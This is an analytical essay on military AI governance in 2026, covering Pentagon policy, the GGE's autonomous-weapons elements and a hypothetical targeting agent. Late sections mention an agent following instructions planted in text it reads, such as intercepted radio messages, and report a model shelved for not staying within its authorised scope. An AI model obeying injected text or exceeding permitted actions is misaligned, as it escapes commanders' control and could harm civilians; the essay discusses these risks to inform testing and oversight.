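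KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives some evidence of what happens inside a ministry. It describes a report of 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most teams had at least begun to follow the Pentagon's six 2021 tenets on responsible AI. But four officials said that their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the office that helps with education on these guidelines, and by February 2026 it had filled three.

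The GAO reviewed only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and an official who does not know about future monitoring may work on a system that will have it. The GAO also measured the projects against the Pentagon's tenets, not the Declaration. Still, the Declaration draws on the same body of policy, and its testing measure depends on monitoring after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction. If monitoring is uncertain in the country that wrote the Declaration, a foreign government's endorsement alone is weak evidence that it monitors its own systems.

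### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued its rules on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. It reissued the directive in January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague, but left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it, though the directive exempts some kinds.

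The directive binds the department's own staff, so an official who skips a review breaks a rule. The Declaration covers much more but is only a promise between governments. The directive's central phrase also relates more directly to the attack, since it concerns judgement about force itself and not just care in handling a system. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has always lacked a clear definition. The department itself decides how much judgement is appropriate, as with Britain's test of context-appropriate involvement.

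The artillery program comes under the Declaration because it is military AI, but it may not come under the directive, which governs weapon systems, because it only advises. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right and should be regulated as one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions instead of replacing them. If the Pentagon adopted the CSIS definition, the senior reviews would cover software that chooses targets. A ministry could still avoid those reviews by having an officer press "approve", even if she gave the decision little thought.

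### The American position in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The memorandum is mainly about getting AI to the armed forces faster. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published one by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

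The memorandum emphasises the chain of command and makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It also requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor the system and take corrective action. This is a firmer demand than the Declaration's example of deactivation, and it applies to decision-support software too, but the corrective action can come after a strike. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help testers know when there is a new version to retest.

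Military doctrine had already begun to change. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June. The guidance says that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and that AI-enhanced decisions will need clear ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The guidance and the official's statement can both be right, because the new chapter is about the future. The directive would not necessarily prevent the change, since the department could call monitoring an appropriate level of judgement and let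 AI initiate actions without rewording the directive.

Some senators want to settle what the phrase means. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems it covers would have to let people supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which investigators could then examine. The bill would create a repository of reports on failures and near misses and forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These requirements are stricter and easier to check than anything in the Declaration. Read literally, the requirement that people be able to intervene would exclude munitions that nobody can stop after release.

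The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that these systems behave as expected. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Even if a law required the tests, there could be too few people to run them.

Just Security's July 2026 analysis *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States has suspended its efforts on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The text does not prevent the other endorsing states from continuing without the United States, but the United States convened the meetings, and no other government has a formal duty to take over that role.

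### The United Nations and the REAIM summits

Meanwhile, work on military AI as a whole has moved towards the United Nations. In late 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for study of military AI beyond weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the resolution a landmark. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which set up informal exchanges among states that took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026.

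According to Just Security, most states at the exchanges wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which every UN member may join. Several wanted the process to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Work on design would address the early stages of the life cycle, but the exchanges produced no standard for those stages.

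The United States had voted against the resolution and did not attend. It considers UN decisions on the future of AI a violation of national sovereignty. Russia also voted against, but attended and submitted a paper. It would accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which also decides by consensus. American objections had kept the commission from meeting formally that year. China voted in favour, supported a new process, and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies.

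Timing was also a difficulty, because the General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October 2026, a month before the CCW's Review Conference decided what would follow the GGE. Governments had to choose between launching a new process in October, which might duplicate the GGE's work, and waiting, which might lose momentum. A UN process on all military AI could do what the Declaration did for decision-support systems, with more states taking part. But if its members adopted the consensus rule to bring in the United States and Russia, any government could again block a standard it might not meet.

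The REAIM summits have continued alongside the Declaration, with a second in Seoul in 2024 and a third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Some observers expected the Spanish summit to be the last, but in June Kenya announced a fourth, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027. The organisers have never invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russian diplomats call the summits an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. The United States has grown cooler towards the summits but has not rejected them, though it has rejected a UN role. Just Security considers them valuable partly because companies attend. Much of the documentation and testing work in the Declaration's measures falls to such companies, which have no seat in the GGE.

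## The elements agreed in Geneva, September 2026

While the Political Declaration was losing its sponsor, the GGE finished formulating elements of an instrument on LAWS, the task states had given it in 2023. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the result as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegations, including those of Russia, the United States and Austria, adopted the text by consensus. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that it is not binding. On Friday 4 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its last day. The talks ended early on Saturday, so some accounts date the report to 4 September and others to 5 September.

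### From 2023 to December 2025

The GGE had last agreed on matters of substance in May 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), delegations concluded that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of autonomous weapons and must not deploy any that cannot be used lawfully. They also concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately.

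In that report, the life cycle is mainly the period during which a state must attend to its legal obligations. Most rules on attacks apply only when someone attacks, so a duty to comply with them during design means little unless someone specifies what engineers should do.

Over the next three years the GGE on LAWS met for thirty days and worked from In den Bosch's rolling text. By 18 December 2025 it had a version with provisional consensus, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was. That version dealt with human control in two places.

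One section concerned use. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS complied with international law, and states should ensure it through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
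- mission parameters that the weapon cannot significantly change without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Another section covered the period before deployment and, where applicable, the whole life cycle. It said states should review weapons legally, test them in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce bias in data sets and automation bias. They should also ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle of LAWS". This went further than principle (c) of 2019, which lets human-machine interaction happen at "various stages". A navy that left all control to its engineers, or all of it to its captains, would not meet the new wording, because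 part of the life cycle would lack human control.

The section's opening words weakened it by saying that states "should" take the listed measures "in addition to their legal obligations". The list included legal review, so a reader could think review was voluntary even for a state bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, asked delegations to delete the phrase because the campaign wanted them to turn the text into a binding instrument.

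Two other provisions applied to the people who make weapons. States "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and developing countermeasures. States also had to take all the prohibitions and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of LAWS.

### What the final week removed

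In den Bosch circulated a new rolling text in June 2026, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August. After three rounds of consultations that month, he opened the last session on 31 August. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegations they had the room for only thirty more hours.

On 3 September he presented a revised draft without the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the report to address the risk of buyers diverting such weapons to others. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned that further cuts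 would endanger the whole package.

Delegations later made further cuts. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

Those last four terms were not in the December text. By July the draft report required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the way LAWS operate and function. The ICRC (2026) valued the provision because, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, it put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons into practice. On 3 September In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in that paragraph as agreed legal language, and tried to keep it by adding explanations. Armenia still welcomed the paragraph's safeguards on reliability that day, so the GGE seems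 to have removed the terms in the last two days of the session.

Side by side, the three versions compare as follows.

| | 2023 report | Rolling text, December 2025 | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | States must comply with international law throughout it | States should ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control across it | Measures against risk at various stages, with no references to design and development |
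| People | Adequate training for operators | Human judgement and control needed for lawful use | Control and human judgement needed for lawful use |
| Limits on use | Types of targets, duration and scope | The same, plus the number of engagements and a defined perimeter | Close to the 2023 wording, at least in the draft of 3 September |
| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | No deployment | No use, manufacture, acquisition or transfer, with a small exception | Restrictions remain, but the chair had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer |

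Human Rights Watch laments the loss of design and development, while In den Bosch emphasises the measures that remain, and both can be right. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the convention's parties a few days after the adoption that the elements include a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. Legal review is one that clearly stayed, and its wording may be firmer than before. The December text said states "should" conduct it. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate included it among the paragraphs that used "must", although the chair had adjusted the paragraph to allow for states' differing obligations.

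The requirement that people understand the weapon also survived, in a weaker form. In December, the requirement was that states should ensure that commanders and operators understood what LAWS could do and what effects to expect. On 3 September, In den Bosch changed this because understanding is hard to guarantee, and states now have to ensure only that the use and effects can be understood. A navy could meet this requirement by providing a clear manual, even if its officers never read it.

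In his summary of the adopted elements, In den Bosch linked the life cycle to measures against risk, and control and human judgement to compliance with the law in armed conflict. The December demand for human control across the whole life cycle therefore seems to have disappeared, leaving something closer to a list of precautions for different stages.

Design work is no less important in practice than before. Suppose a navy buys a drone boat that patrols a strait and attacks enemy landing craft. If the elements call for a way to deactivate it, an engineer has to install a radio link or a timer to disable it. But the elements don't expressly require anyone at the design stage to ask whether the officer on shore will be able to control the boat, so a shipyard could overlook the question without departing from the text.

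Human Rights Watch also says that the final text narrows the law it covers from all international law to IHL alone, but this loss may be smaller than reported. In den Bosch described the adopted requirement as concerning international law applicable in armed conflict, which is close to wording the United States had proposed during the week. Norway told the GGE that the American wording meant much the same as a general reference to applicable international law, since it would include human rights law as far as that applies in war. Israel had wanted to mention only IHL, so if In den Bosch's description follows the text, Israel did not get all it asked for.

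### Which noun is human

The December text put "human" before both judgement and control, but the adopted phrase, "control and human judgement", puts it only before judgement. The adopted phrase also omits "context-appropriate", and delegations debated a separate paragraph on the circumstances that people should consider. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) had already noted disputes over what the old phrase meant.

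Early in the final week, delegations spent an afternoon debating the new order. The United Nations transcript is machine-made, so the exact wording of some proposals is uncertain, but the arguments are clear. Israel welcomed the change because, it said, the old pairing was easily read as a demand for continuous human control while the weapon operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design the system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon. This is the life-cycle view in its purest form, and Israel used it to argue that nobody needs to supervise the weapon after activation.

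Pakistan replied that only people set a boundary, limit a flight or keep the means to switch a weapon off. It argued that if the text attached "human" only to judgement, a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself. It also wanted the text to put judgement first, because people use judgement to decide what the law requires and control to carry out that decision. Japan agreed with this account of how the two are related but supported the new order.

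Norway was sceptical too. Its delegate argued that machines are taking over more and more tasks from people, and that the word "human" before "control" keeps people at the centre of the use of force and makes clear that they must be able to apply the outcome of their judgements to the weapon. But Norway did not think the old phrase meant constant direct control, and said people could contribute to control at various stages of the life cycle. It was prepared to accept the new order if the rest of the package preserved the substance.

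Panama said that human control was the reason states had set up the GGE. It rejected the complaint that the idea was new or vague, since states had discussed it for more than ten years. It also said that without human control, nobody could establish who was legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon broke the law. Panama preferred the old order but accepted the new one, provided that the GGE added a proposal by Ireland. Canada also preferred the old order, but could accept the new one if the paragraph kept the role of people in deciding how much control was necessary.

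The next sentence mattered more than the order of the words. In den Bosch had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with the law.

This would work well for the drone boat if nothing changed. At dawn an officer studies the strait, sees only landing craft, determines that attacks there will be lawful, and launches. At noon forty fishing boats leave the harbour. Pakistan pointed out that the proviso would already have been satisfied at dawn, whether or not the officer could restrain the boat afterwards. Norway based the same objection on existing law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges a military to take constant care to spare civilians, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

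Ireland's proposal addressed the problem by adding that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement while the system operates. With that capacity, the officer could recall the boat at noon, or the boat's software could keep it away from the harbour.

Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where an incoming threat leaves only seconds to respond. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement at the moment the law requires it. On this reading an air-defence gun raises no difficulty, because the law hardly requires a fresh judgement in the seconds before a missile hits. It does require one for a boat that patrols for a day, because the officer has time to learn about the fishing boats. Norway's answer is convincing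 for a weapon whose crew can still reach it, though a navy that operates under radio silence would have to accept shorter patrols.

Israel rejected Ireland's wording but also thought that In den Bosch's version demanded too much. People might read it as requiring a human determination for each use, which in Israel's view IHL does not require and which hardly fits with indirect control. Israel proposed a paragraph under which people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use complies with the law. Only the outcome would then matter, and an outcome can be lawful by luck. A boat that nobody assessed might sink only landing craft on its first patrol, and under the Israeli wording nobody could object until a later patrol broke the law.

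According to Pakistan, the United States stood between these positions. It had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but saw a difference over what "giving effect" requires. If a commander only has to act with care and diligence, she can meet the standard with a weapon that nobody can restrain, even though she lacks the capacity to control it. Reuters also reported that Washington wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgement.

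The ICRC wanted people to control a weapon's effects in each attack. It shared New Zealand's concern that people should act on their determinations about compliance, not just make them. The British delegate suggested linking judgement to the measures that put it into effect.

On the eve of adoption, In den Bosch could say only that many delegations accepted the paragraph and some still had concerns. He later described the final version as requiring control and human judgement and specifying how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch writes that the same report affirms the need for "human control and judgment". The campaigners' reading is natural, but a government that wants to avoid it can now point to the word order, which puts "human" after "control".

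### A minimum or a menu

Delegations disagreed just as sharply about whether the measures of control were compulsory. Israel wanted the list to begin with the words "can include, where appropriate", because it saw the measures as practical tools for particular situations. It said South Korea and the United States understood the list the same way. Canada did not think the measures were existing obligations or that they all had to be applied together. Bangladesh feared that permissive wording would make essential safeguards optional.

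The ICRC had the stronger argument. It pointed out that the draft only required users to be able to take certain measures, such as limiting the area or deactivating the weapon, and did not require them to take every measure each time. A state that cannot accept even a requirement to be able to limit its weapon would have trouble showing that it can anticipate the effects of an attack. In den Bosch's proposed opening did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional. Norway called this clever, and Pakistan, which wanted the measures to be mandatory, preferred it to an openly optional list.

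In den Bosch's suggestions no longer included the number of engagements among the limits, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered it, but considered it very practical to limit how many attacks a weapon may make before someone must authorise it again. If the drone boat carries twelve rockets and must stop after three, an officer has to look at the strait again before it fires the fourth. This is one of the few limits that bring a person back in after launch without requiring anyone to watch continuously.

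Delegations also disagreed about the rule on changes to the mission. Israel wanted to drop the condition that a human must carry out or authorise any change, and to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. It argued that a system could lawfully update itself within limits that people had set beforehand. Turkey's closing statement shows that a rule on changes made by the system reached the last stage of the talks.

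### What a weapon is capable of

The characterisation of LAWS adopted in paragraph 25 no longer depends on a fixed arrangement of parts. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the wording. A LAWS combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together", and the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results even if no operator intervenes.

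According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record the GGE's understanding that the words about capability apply to everything that follows them. Delegations had considered proposals based on a system's intended purpose or primary function, but had not adopted them. A navy therefore cannot take a drone boat that carries rockets out of the category by calling it a minesweeper.

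The lethality requirement excludes less than it seems to. The December draft provided that a weapon remained a LAWS even if its users could use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. In den Bosch explained that the adopted sentence and the sub-paragraph on effects belong together, so any system with the capability counts when someone uses it. Most weapons that can sink a ship or destroy a radar can also kill the people aboard or nearby, but a device that only jams a drone's radio would probably fall outside the definition.

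In den Bosch also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets" in the final paragraph, after some delegations asked what it meant. He said it refers to a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Limiting the system to a category within which it chooses targets does not take the weapon out of the characterisation. If officers have found six landing craft and send the boat against those six, the weapon may fall outside the characterisation, but if they tell it to attack any landing craft in the strait, it falls inside. The distinction is sensible because in the first case a person has judged the actual targets, though a formation can scatter or mix with other ships before the boat arrives.

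Sari thinks "operating together" is looser than the chair's earlier wording, "functionally integrated technological components" (quoted in Sari 2026, a working paper on target selection). The earlier wording would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that the new words convey the same meaning and avoid terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers normally design integrated parts for each other, whereas parts that operate together may be brought together for a single attack.

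Sari describes a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, an analytical program processes the data, and one of several weapons strikes. Each part's role may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The characterisation, read literally, might then cover components that are not weapons, simply because they can contribute to a strike. Sari notes that states might have to review such components under Article 36, and that it is unclear whether delegations intended this.

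This creates problems for any account of control that runs over a life cycle. Engineers, testers and lawyers need to know what they are controlling. A navy can follow one model of drone boat from design to disposal, but the parts of a changing network have different makers, ages and test records, and what the characterisation describes may exist for only half an hour. Sari calls the formula a mixed success that leaves key questions for any future negotiation.

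### Turkey's understandings

On Friday evening, before the final round, Turkey's delegate asked to put several understandings on the record. Other states had made similar points during the week, but she brought them together, and the United Nations transcript records them at length.

Turkey called the text a technical reference and accepted the elements on the basis that they created no new legal obligations and did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. It understood "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already had. It did not accept that sentences containing the word stated customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

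Turkey understood the references to control and human judgement to set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and to require no constant direct control. It also understood that the rule on mission parameters did not prohibit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. On this reading, the drone boat could change course around a reef without asking for approval. Self-protection is more troublesome, because if a fishing boat approaches at speed and the software classifies it as an attacker, the drone boat may attack civilians without any human having considered that attack.

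Turkey's last understanding was that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data sets. The December text had a milder version of this: states that voluntarily exchanged their practices on legal review should bear in mind commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

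Governments have good reasons to protect code, because an enemy who obtained it could learn how to deceive the weapon. But a state that buys the drone boat abroad may need to know something about the training data to find out whether it included any fishing boats. Without that knowledge, the state can test the finished boat but will learn only about the situations its trials include. The understanding leaves a buyer free to demand the data in a contract, but in Turkey's view the buyer cannot cite the elements if the supplier refuses.

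In den Bosch agreed to record the statement, and no other delegation took the floor to respond. The statement gives one state's reading and does not alter the text. But a consensus document means only what its parties were willing to accept, so a government that later invoked the elements against Turkey would first have to answer this statement.

### The mandate of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November.

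Governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements, and said that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the questions left over from the final week. Russia hoped that the conference would endorse the report, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that LAWS could make war less harmful. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China supported developing rules further within the convention and expected a mandate that everyone could accept.

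By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict LAWS. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule.

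The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the new mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, and the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thorneycroft, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that in October 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations.

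Under the mandate, the argument about legal force now comes at the end of the work instead of the start. This may help, because governments can settle what commanders and testers should do before they decide whether to bind themselves. It also lets a government that expects to refuse a treaty take part while others write the text, and gives it a reason to keep the text weak in case it becomes a treaty. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer, which In den Bosch had set aside for such a negotiation, can now come back if no delegation blocks it.

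## A general-purpose agent taken through the texts

In this hypothetical case, an army brigade is fighting in farmland while the enemy's mobile rocket launchers shell a town behind it. The brigade's staff uses a general-purpose agent that a civilian firm sells as a cloud service, so the model runs on the firm's computers. The firm's other customers use the same agent to write software and settle insurance claims. Army engineers have written a program that sends drone pictures, maps and radio reports to the agent and returns its answers. The brigade's state is a party to Additional Protocol I, has endorsed the Political Declaration and has joined the consensus on the 2026 elements.

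In version A, the agent only proposes targets. It might report that a vehicle in an orchard is probably a launcher and attach a picture. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, and a gun crew fires.

In version B, the agent also directs loitering munitions. The officer orders it to attack rocket launchers inside a 5 km by 5 km box for 30 minutes, with at most three engagements. Within those limits, the agent works out which vehicles are launchers and sends munitions against them, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

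### Which version is an autonomous weapon

Version B fits the characterisation that the GGE adopted in September 2026. The munitions are weapons, the agent and the army's program are technological components, and together they can find, choose and strike a vehicle with people in it without an operator's intervention. On the chair's reading, the designers' purpose makes no difference, even though the firm built the agent as an office assistant. The officer's order does not change the result either, because she chose a kind of target and left the agent to choose the vehicles.

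If she had located three launchers herself and sent the munitions against those three, the system might fall outside the characterisation, under the exception for a "specific group of targets". Delegations argued over that phrase during the final week. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a Korean article by a campaigner who attended, reports that the ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan feared that a government could call everything that matched a data profile a specific group. A weapon that picked its own targets would then fall outside the characterisation. The GGE kept "specific group of targets". The chair's recorded understanding, that the people responsible for the attack must have determined the group themselves, closes most of this gap, but it is in a meeting record, not in the characterisation.

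Whether version A is a LAWS depends on how the army has connected the agent to the guns. If the officer reads a proposal on her screen and telephones the battery, the agent cannot fire anything, and version A is a decision-support system. But if her click sends the order straight to the guns, and an administrator can change a setting so that the program no longer waits for the click, version A resembles a ship's gun in manual mode, which can identify, select and engage targets by itself once somebody turns a switch. Because the characterisation depends on capability, there is a good case that this form of version A is a LAWS even while an officer approves every shot.

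An agent also raises a difficulty that the ship's gun does not, because its abilities depend largely on the accounts and tools people give it, whereas the gun's follow from its parts. If the brigade's network lets the agent's account send messages to the battery's fire-control computer, the agent may be able to order a strike even though nobody planned for that. A lawyer classifying version A should therefore read the agent's list of permissions before the firm's product description.

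A government could reply that this reading goes too far, since almost any modern weapon could fire without an operator after enough reprogramming. It seems reasonable to count only what the system can do as the army has assembled it, not what it could do after further engineering. This narrower reading includes the click that can be removed and the permission granted carelessly, and it excludes the telephone. It would also limit the problem Sari raises in his EJIL: Talk! post, that individual parts of a network might fall within the characterisation merely because they could contribute to a strike.

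The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers both versions. It defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include "generating recommendations" and tasks that stay entirely "in the digital realm". On the natural reading, the agent's civilian origin does not matter, because the measures apply to a state's military AI capabilities, and the agent becomes such a capability when the brigade uses it to find targets.

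Some analysts consider the Geneva talks too narrow for this reason. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, an AFP report published just before the November conference, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy complains that the agenda leaves out much of the battlefield use of AI, particularly in generating targets. He cites the 2026 war against Iran, in which he says American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. Version A could lead to hundreds of strikes in a day, compared with the three that Version B can make in a mission. If the officer uses a telephone, Version A comes under the voluntary Declaration but not the elements.

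All of these texts set expectations for governments, not companies, so an army engineer who needs information from the firm cannot cite them to demand it. But she can cite them to her own ministry as a reason not to use the agent until the firm cooperates.

### Design and "well-defined uses"

Two groups of engineers design the system. Before the brigade became a customer, the firm's engineers chose the training data, taught the model to follow instructions and decided which requests it should refuse. The army's engineers design everything around the model, including its instructions, its tools and the form of its answers. They would want to ask the firm whether the training pictures included rocket launchers and the farm machinery that looks like them, which mistakes the firm has already found, and what the model does when two instructions conflict.

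The Declaration gives them some support, since under it defence personnel should be able to audit the data sources, design procedures and documentation of military AI. A ministry that orders a purpose-built program can make this a condition of the order. If it wants a finished commercial product, it has to obtain the records afterwards or do without the product. A state that used the agent without the records would fall short of the measure, but nobody would enforce it.

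The elements help even less, because the adopted version no longer refers to design and development. Turkey's understanding that nothing in the report requires anyone to share training data also favours the firm. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called on states to prevent bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. Only the firm can check the data, so the army can look for bias only in the agent's answers.

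The brigade can easily meet half of the Declaration's measure on "explicit, well-defined uses" by writing down that it will use the agent to find rocket launchers in farmland from drone pictures less than ten minutes old. The other half requires engineers to design the system for that use, and nobody designed the model for it. A state can answer that the measure applies to the whole arrangement, which the army's engineers did design for this use. This is a fair reading, but the written definition then constrains the system less than it would constrain an ordinary program.

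A program trained only to recognise launchers can give a wrong answer, but it cannot do a different job. The agent can also search the brigade's files, write and run code, or send a message, if its tools allow. It may also follow instructions in text it reads while working, such as an intercepted radio message. A defined use sets out what people have permitted a general-purpose agent to do, but it limits what the agent does only if somebody removes the tools that the use does not require.

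### Testing and the value of a clean record

An army trials team would test both versions, and it could do much of the work without the firm's help. It can show the agent pictures of launchers, milk tankers and combine harvesters and count the mistakes. Because an agent may answer the same question differently when asked again, the team has to repeat each scene many times, so it would need the firm to keep the model unchanged during the trials and to allow enough use of the service. It would also want the firm's own test results.

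Delegations in Geneva spent part of the last week discussing how realistic such tests should be. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico wanted the tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, while the United Kingdom thought simulations might not be necessary when a state could establish performance by other means. Ukraine's view is the safer one for the agent. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs. Good results in summer wheat may therefore be a poor guide to performance in ploughed fields.

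Even realistic tests can miss rare failures. Suppose the team runs version B through 300 simulated engagements and the agent never breaks its orders. A system that failed once in every 100 engagements would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300, so the team can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below one in 100. A brigade that flew ten missions a day, with three engagements each, would reach 300 engagements in ten days and, at a failure rate of one in 100, should expect three failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 engagements without a failure, and it would have to start again with each new model.

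Evidence from a civilian firm suggests that a model's obedience to limits needs testing separately from its skill. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions people had permitted. The case also supports testing, since OpenAI found the fault before customers received the model and acted on it. But the fault appeared in a new model from a leading firm, so an army cannot assume that more capable models will follow orders more reliably.

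The shelving shows only that tests can give a firm grounds to hold a model back. A failed test does not reveal how often a model that passes will later exceed its authority. Scope also means something different in the two settings. A firm may test whether an agent stays out of files and accounts that a customer has not opened to it, while the brigade needs it to leave alone a tractor 200 metres outside the box. An agent could do well at one and badly at the other. None of the texts would entitle the brigade to see results like OpenAI's, so it would depend on the firm or a newspaper to disclose them.

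The adopted elements give the trials team no standard for judging its results. During the debate, Australia argued that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, and Singapore supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Such wording would have required someone to ask whether an officer could foresee what the agent would do, but the GGE dropped predictability and reliability altogether. The issue is still open for the next group of experts. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that, after the November conference, the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, but an instrument that did so would have to specify how much unpredictability is too much.

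### Legal review and a supplier's update

The ministry's lawyers would have to review version B under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, because putting the agent in charge of the munitions makes a new weapon even if the army has used the munitions for years. They would need the trial results, an identifier for the exact version of the model, and notice of any change. It is less clear that they have to do anything for version A with a telephone. The Declaration mentions legal reviews as one example of an "appropriate step" for all military AI, so a ministry could choose another step.

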